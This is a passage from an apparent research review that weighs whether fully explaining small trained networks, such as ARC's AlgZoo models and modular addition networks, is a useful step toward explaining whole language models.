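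The number of possible instructions grows much faster than the number of parts. The 10,000 parts in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied form about 50 million pairs, and the 205 parts needed on a typical token form about 21,000. Most pairs probably don't interact, but a complete explanation has to establish that. Parts can also interact in larger groups, because the functions between layers are not linear. Yan and colleagues saw such interactions among their units, so adding up each unit's separate effects may give the wrong answer.

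Larger models have far more parts to follow. Tigges and colleagues tested a Qwen model that sends each token to only a few of its MLP blocks. According to inneratom-ai, the model needed the 320 strongest neurons in every layer on every token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, even with one block left untouched. A person who could describe all 320 would still have to explain how they lead to the 320 in the next layer, and the neurons may differ for the next token.

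A convincing test would give a program only written descriptions of a model's parts and how they interact, and ask it to predict the next word. Researchers have passed something like this test for a network that adds modulo 113, and for a few choices in sparse models, such as which quotation mark to write. No one has come close for a whole language model, even a small one. Fewer people may now try. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from full understanding over the past year and towards work that could affect AI safety within about 18 months.

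## Whether small models are a good test case

Researchers can read how a small network adds modulo 113, but nobody can do the same for a whole language model, and people disagree about how good a test small networks are. In a 2019 comment on evhub's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Wei Dai suggested testing whether anyone could turn a network with about 100 neurons that solves a toy problem back into readable code. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, replied that the team was already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model.

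ARC thinks researchers have put too much work into partially understanding large, incredibly complex models, and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

### Do small models have to come first?

ARC considers fully understanding AlgZoo's networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. It thinks explaining a few hundred parameters will probably have to become pretty easy before anyone can explain billions.

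ARC's argument works only if a language model's method for finding the second-largest of ten numbers is at least as hard to explain as a 16-neuron recurrent network's. A complete explanation of the language model would have to cover its own method but not the recurrent network's, and the two may differ. The recurrent network receives each number once and has to store everything it will need later in 16 activations. A transformer keeps separate activations for every token and can compare the numbers directly, so its method could be easier to explain.

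The closest available comparison supports ARC, because the larger model used a messier method. Small networks learned a compact method for modular addition, while Llama 3 8B does ordinary addition with a large collection of unreliable rules. However, this is only one comparison, and the two tasks are not identical.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as ARC's 432-parameter network, yet people have reverse engineered it much more fully. They used a looser standard than ARC's, but the gap in size is so large that a researcher who fails on the 432-parameter network might well succeed on a bigger one that has learned its task more cleanly.

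### Easy parts and hard parts

Christiano favoured small models for a different reason. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he worried that researchers would move to larger models too early, because the most readable parts of a model get easier to understand as models grow, while the least readable parts get harder. Researchers who studied the clearest examples would then see steady progress, even though a full explanation must also cover the hardest parts.

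In sparse language models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to read than those in the circuits researchers isolated, so the choice of examples matters. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that the gap between the two groups widens with model size. To test that, researchers would have to score a random sample of parts in models of several sizes and report the worst scores as well as the best.

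Christiano expected small models to be more tractable, but he was somewhat more excited about large language models because he thought their problems were more likely to resemble those of future systems. He also accepted that a project on a tiny network for reading handwritten digits might become an exercise in clarifying what it means to "understand" a linear regression. ARC's work on the 10-parameter network was partly an exercise of this kind, but it was still useful because it gave ARC a worked example of an explanation that met its standard.

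### What one solved model teaches about the next

Gao hopes that each fully understood model will make the next one easier to understand, which is why he plans to start with GPT-1. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he suggests that researchers who understand small models rigorously may find patterns that recur inside them, and can then use those patterns to build more efficient methods. One commenter would start smaller, with one-layer models, and move on to two and then four layers only after fully understanding the previous size.

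Whether small models are a good test case depends on what Olah calls universality, the tendency of the same features and circuits to appear in different networks. He draws a comparison with biology, where studying one species would reveal little about the others if every species had cells with completely different parts. Without universality, interpretability researchers would have to concentrate on a few models especially important to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

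Findings from small models have a mixed record of carrying over to other networks. Researchers have found what looks like the known modular addition circuit inside a network trained on a larger arithmetic task. ARC extended its method of checking regions from 10 parameters to 32 by adding approximate symmetries, but could not extend it to 432. A lesson from one network can also mislead people about another. The matrix explanation of networks that combine shuffles was a generalised version of the modular addition algorithm, and it was probably wrong.

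### The valley of confused abstractions

A possible objection to small models comes from Olah's graph of how readable models are against how capable they are. As evhub's post describes it, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to read. Slightly stronger models fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", where they are much harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Concepts then become clearer as models approach roughly human-level performance, and beyond that they stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Olah called evhub's post "a pretty accurate description" of his views. If the graph is right, some small networks may be harder to read than the models people care about, and failing to explain the small ones would be little evidence that the others can't be explained.

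Olah later wrote in a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* that people should not take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, based on informal observations of vision models. A network for reading handwritten digits was easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Large convolutional networks were perhaps slightly easier to understand than the network with one hidden layer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was noticeably more readable, and InceptionV1 seemed more readable still.

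He also suggested that weaker models may overfit by learning quirks of their training examples, that later models may have less superposition, or that the pattern may be specific to vision. He suspected a mixture of causes, and thought superposition was the main one in language models. The cause matters for AlgZoo because researchers can avoid overfitting there by generating as many lists of random numbers as they like, but a shortage of capacity could be a problem for a network with 16 neurons.

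Nanda doubted that the valley exists in language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to read than large ones. The post's writer answered that this fits the graph if one-layer transformers come before the valley and today's large models are still inside it. The idea is hard to test because the graph has no scale for capability, so almost any result fits somewhere on it.

Another commenter cites a more systematic study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which uses more than 120,000 responses from people who judged 767 units in nine vision models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), and the newest seemed even harder than older ones. So the improvement Olah noticed from AlexNet to InceptionV1 did not continue. But the study compared only capable models, and very weak ones may still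 be harder to interpret.

A network may be hard to reverse engineer even if its concepts are clear. In a review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan pointed out that people easily understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering them from the brain's wiring.

One version of Olah's idea roughly fits the small networks people have studied. The 10-parameter network and the modular addition network are almost always right, and both have clean algorithms. Casper's network makes more mistakes and had largely memorised its data. The 432-parameter network makes even more mistakes, and most of it remains unexplained. Perhaps a network that has not learned an exact solution has to approximate one, and approximations contain more details to explain. These are only four networks, and they also differ in size and task. But if the pattern holds, it is a reason to doubt that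 language models will be easier to explain, because no language model predicts text perfectly.

### One task, many solutions

Someone might explain a small network correctly and still learn little about other networks trained on the same task. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, using 3,400 recurrent networks and four tasks. The networks had to remember the latest signal on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate waves of a requested frequency, or track a position from speed and direction. The researchers trained networks in groups of 50, starting each from different random weights and stopping at about the same error.

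They then measured how much the networks differed in three respects:

- **Weights:** the distance between two networks' tables of recurrent weights, after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible.
- **Dynamics:** the difference between simple rules fitted to predict each network's next state from earlier ones.
- **Behaviour:** the spread of the networks' errors on sequences or delays twice as long as those in training.

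| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| More feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalties that favour sparse or simple weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning here means that training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The researchers found the effect of size when they held feature learning constant. In ordinary training, widening a network often reduces feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied instead.

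These results are a reason to distrust conclusions from one small network, since networks differ most from one another when they are small and their tasks are easy. In a summary of the work, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers who want to find shared mechanisms to use larger networks, harder tasks or penalties on the weights. This advice gives some support to Gao's hope and to training models with sparse weights. However, two networks can have similar dynamics that nobody can read. They can also have similar dynamics on familiar inputs but behave differently on longer ones, as happened when networks did more feature learning.

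Even very small networks can learn different solutions to the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes a two-neuron network that can reach several, depending on its starting weights. In larger networks, tests outside the training range helped reveal which solution each had learned.

Ordinary training may also find only some of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find others by penalising each new network if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved standard tasks without the stable states that recurrent networks usually use to hold information, so a reader who expected the usual algorithm would have misread them. Some also did better in difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

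Differences between training runs can be useful if researchers study enough runs, because they can only tell lasting features from accidents by comparing repeated runs. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the neurons behind one rhythm stayed largely independent of the others across runs, even though the networks' overall structures differed. ARC's challenge partly allows for such comparisons by including networks with different starting weights.

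### Tight budgets and known answers

Very small networks may also have tangled solutions because they have too few neurons for tidy ones. ARC's 16-neuron network is too small to copy the 22-neuron one ARC built by hand, so each of its neurons may have to do part of several calculations. But small size does not always rule out a tidy solution. ARC found perfect weights for the two-neuron network, and training still produced a slightly distorted version of them.

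Researchers could test this by training a 32-neuron version of the same design, which would have 1,376 parameters. If its neurons turned out to be much easier to read, the 16-neuron network would be a poor guide to larger models.

Researchers also know how to solve an algorithmic task before they look inside the network, so they may see their own solution there. Olah gives an example from vision. A model that recognises dogs contains a dog-head detector, and the layer before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. These predict a dog's head so well that a simple classifier trained on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog-head feature there, even though the network only computes one in the next layer.

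ARC's test guards against this to some extent. Someone who knows how to find the second-largest number can predict every correct answer, but can't predict that the network will be wrong 4.7% of the time. Estimating the error rate requires knowing where the network departs from the ideal algorithm. The test offers much less protection on a network that never makes mistakes.

### Artificial inputs and real knowledge

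The numbers in AlgZoo's lists are drawn independently from a normal distribution, so researchers can state exactly which inputs an explanation has to cover, which nobody can do for ordinary text. This difference seems to matter, since most of Astra's failures on trained weights came from problems that depended on data it had not seen.

However, artificial inputs are not always easier. One commenter under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* suggested that separate symbols suit clean, logical algorithms better than continuous quantities do. Language models and modular addition networks both receive separate symbols, while the networks that find the second-largest number receive continuous values, so modular addition may be closer to language in this respect.

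Small networks also have almost no room for facts. At 32 bits per weight, 432 parameters can hold at most 13,824 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, which is less than a page of plain text. A language model has to store names, dates and word meanings as well as procedures. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC's most ambitious goals include separating what a model has learned about its environment from its computational machinery. AlgZoo hardly tests whether people can make that separation, though it does test how well they can explain the machinery.

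### What success and failure can show

Success on a small network shows that people can find a readable explanation for at least one trained network. It is weak evidence that they could explain a large model, because small networks have known tasks and exact inputs and store almost no facts, all of which make the work easier. Researchers also often choose networks that look readable.

The best evidence that success on small models carries over to larger ones comes from explanations of one network that correctly predict the behavior of others. For example, the explanation of a bracket circuit in a sparse language model predicted a mistake that ordinary dense models also made. This is evidence that one small algorithm, or at least its weakness, carries over, but not that someone could combine thousands of such algorithms into an explanation of a whole model.

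Failure on a small network is more informative in one way, because many of the usual explanations for failure don't apply. ARC's researchers know the task and every weight, and can generate any input they want. They still cannot estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Current methods are therefore not ready to produce what ARC would count as a complete explanation of a large model.

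ARC's strict limit on computation is not much of an excuse either, because the same limit applied to a large language model would allow far more computation in total but a similar amount per weight. A method competing with 1,000 runs of the small network is allowed about 2.9 million multiplications, or roughly 6,700 for each weight. An 8-billion-parameter language model uses each weight about once per token, so 1,000 runs on ten tokens would allow about 10,000 multiplications for each weight.

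The failure is much weaker evidence that no explanation exists. The network may have had too few neurons or learned an unusual solution, or researchers may not have tried hard enough. They could blame the difficulty on neural networks in general only if it persisted across many starting weights and in networks with spare neurons.

### What a better test would need

A good test model would contain structure that came from training and make some mistakes that researchers could not predict from the task alone. Researchers should be able to specify its inputs exactly, vary its size and train many copies with little compute. It should need to learn facts as well as a procedure.

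| Property | Random networks | Algorithmic networks | Sparse language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure from training | None | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly specified inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistakes to predict | No task, so no mistakes | Yes, unless accuracy is perfect | Yes |
| Room for a tidy solution | No solution to learn | Doubtful with 16 neurons | More room, but at a high cost |
| Facts as well as procedures | None | Almost none | Yes |
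| Cheap copies | Yes | Yes | No |

Random networks are good for testing estimation methods because nobody can pass by recognising a familiar algorithm, but they cannot test whether people can find an algorithm produced by training. Hilton and colleagues chose random networks for ARC's contest partly because designing good estimators for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models".

Algorithmic networks come closest to a controlled experiment, especially if researchers include imperfect ones and do not select networks for readability. Sparse language models are the most realistic of the three, but researchers train them to be easier to read, so success on them may not carry over to ordinary models.

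None of these models lets researchers control facts and procedures separately. Researchers could do so by ranking 1,000 invented objects in a random order and training a small network to pick the second-highest of any ten. The network would have to memorise the ranking, which contains about 8,500 bits, and learn a procedure for comparing objects. Researchers could then change the number of objects, the number of neurons and the starting weights one at a time, and see which changes make their explanations fail.
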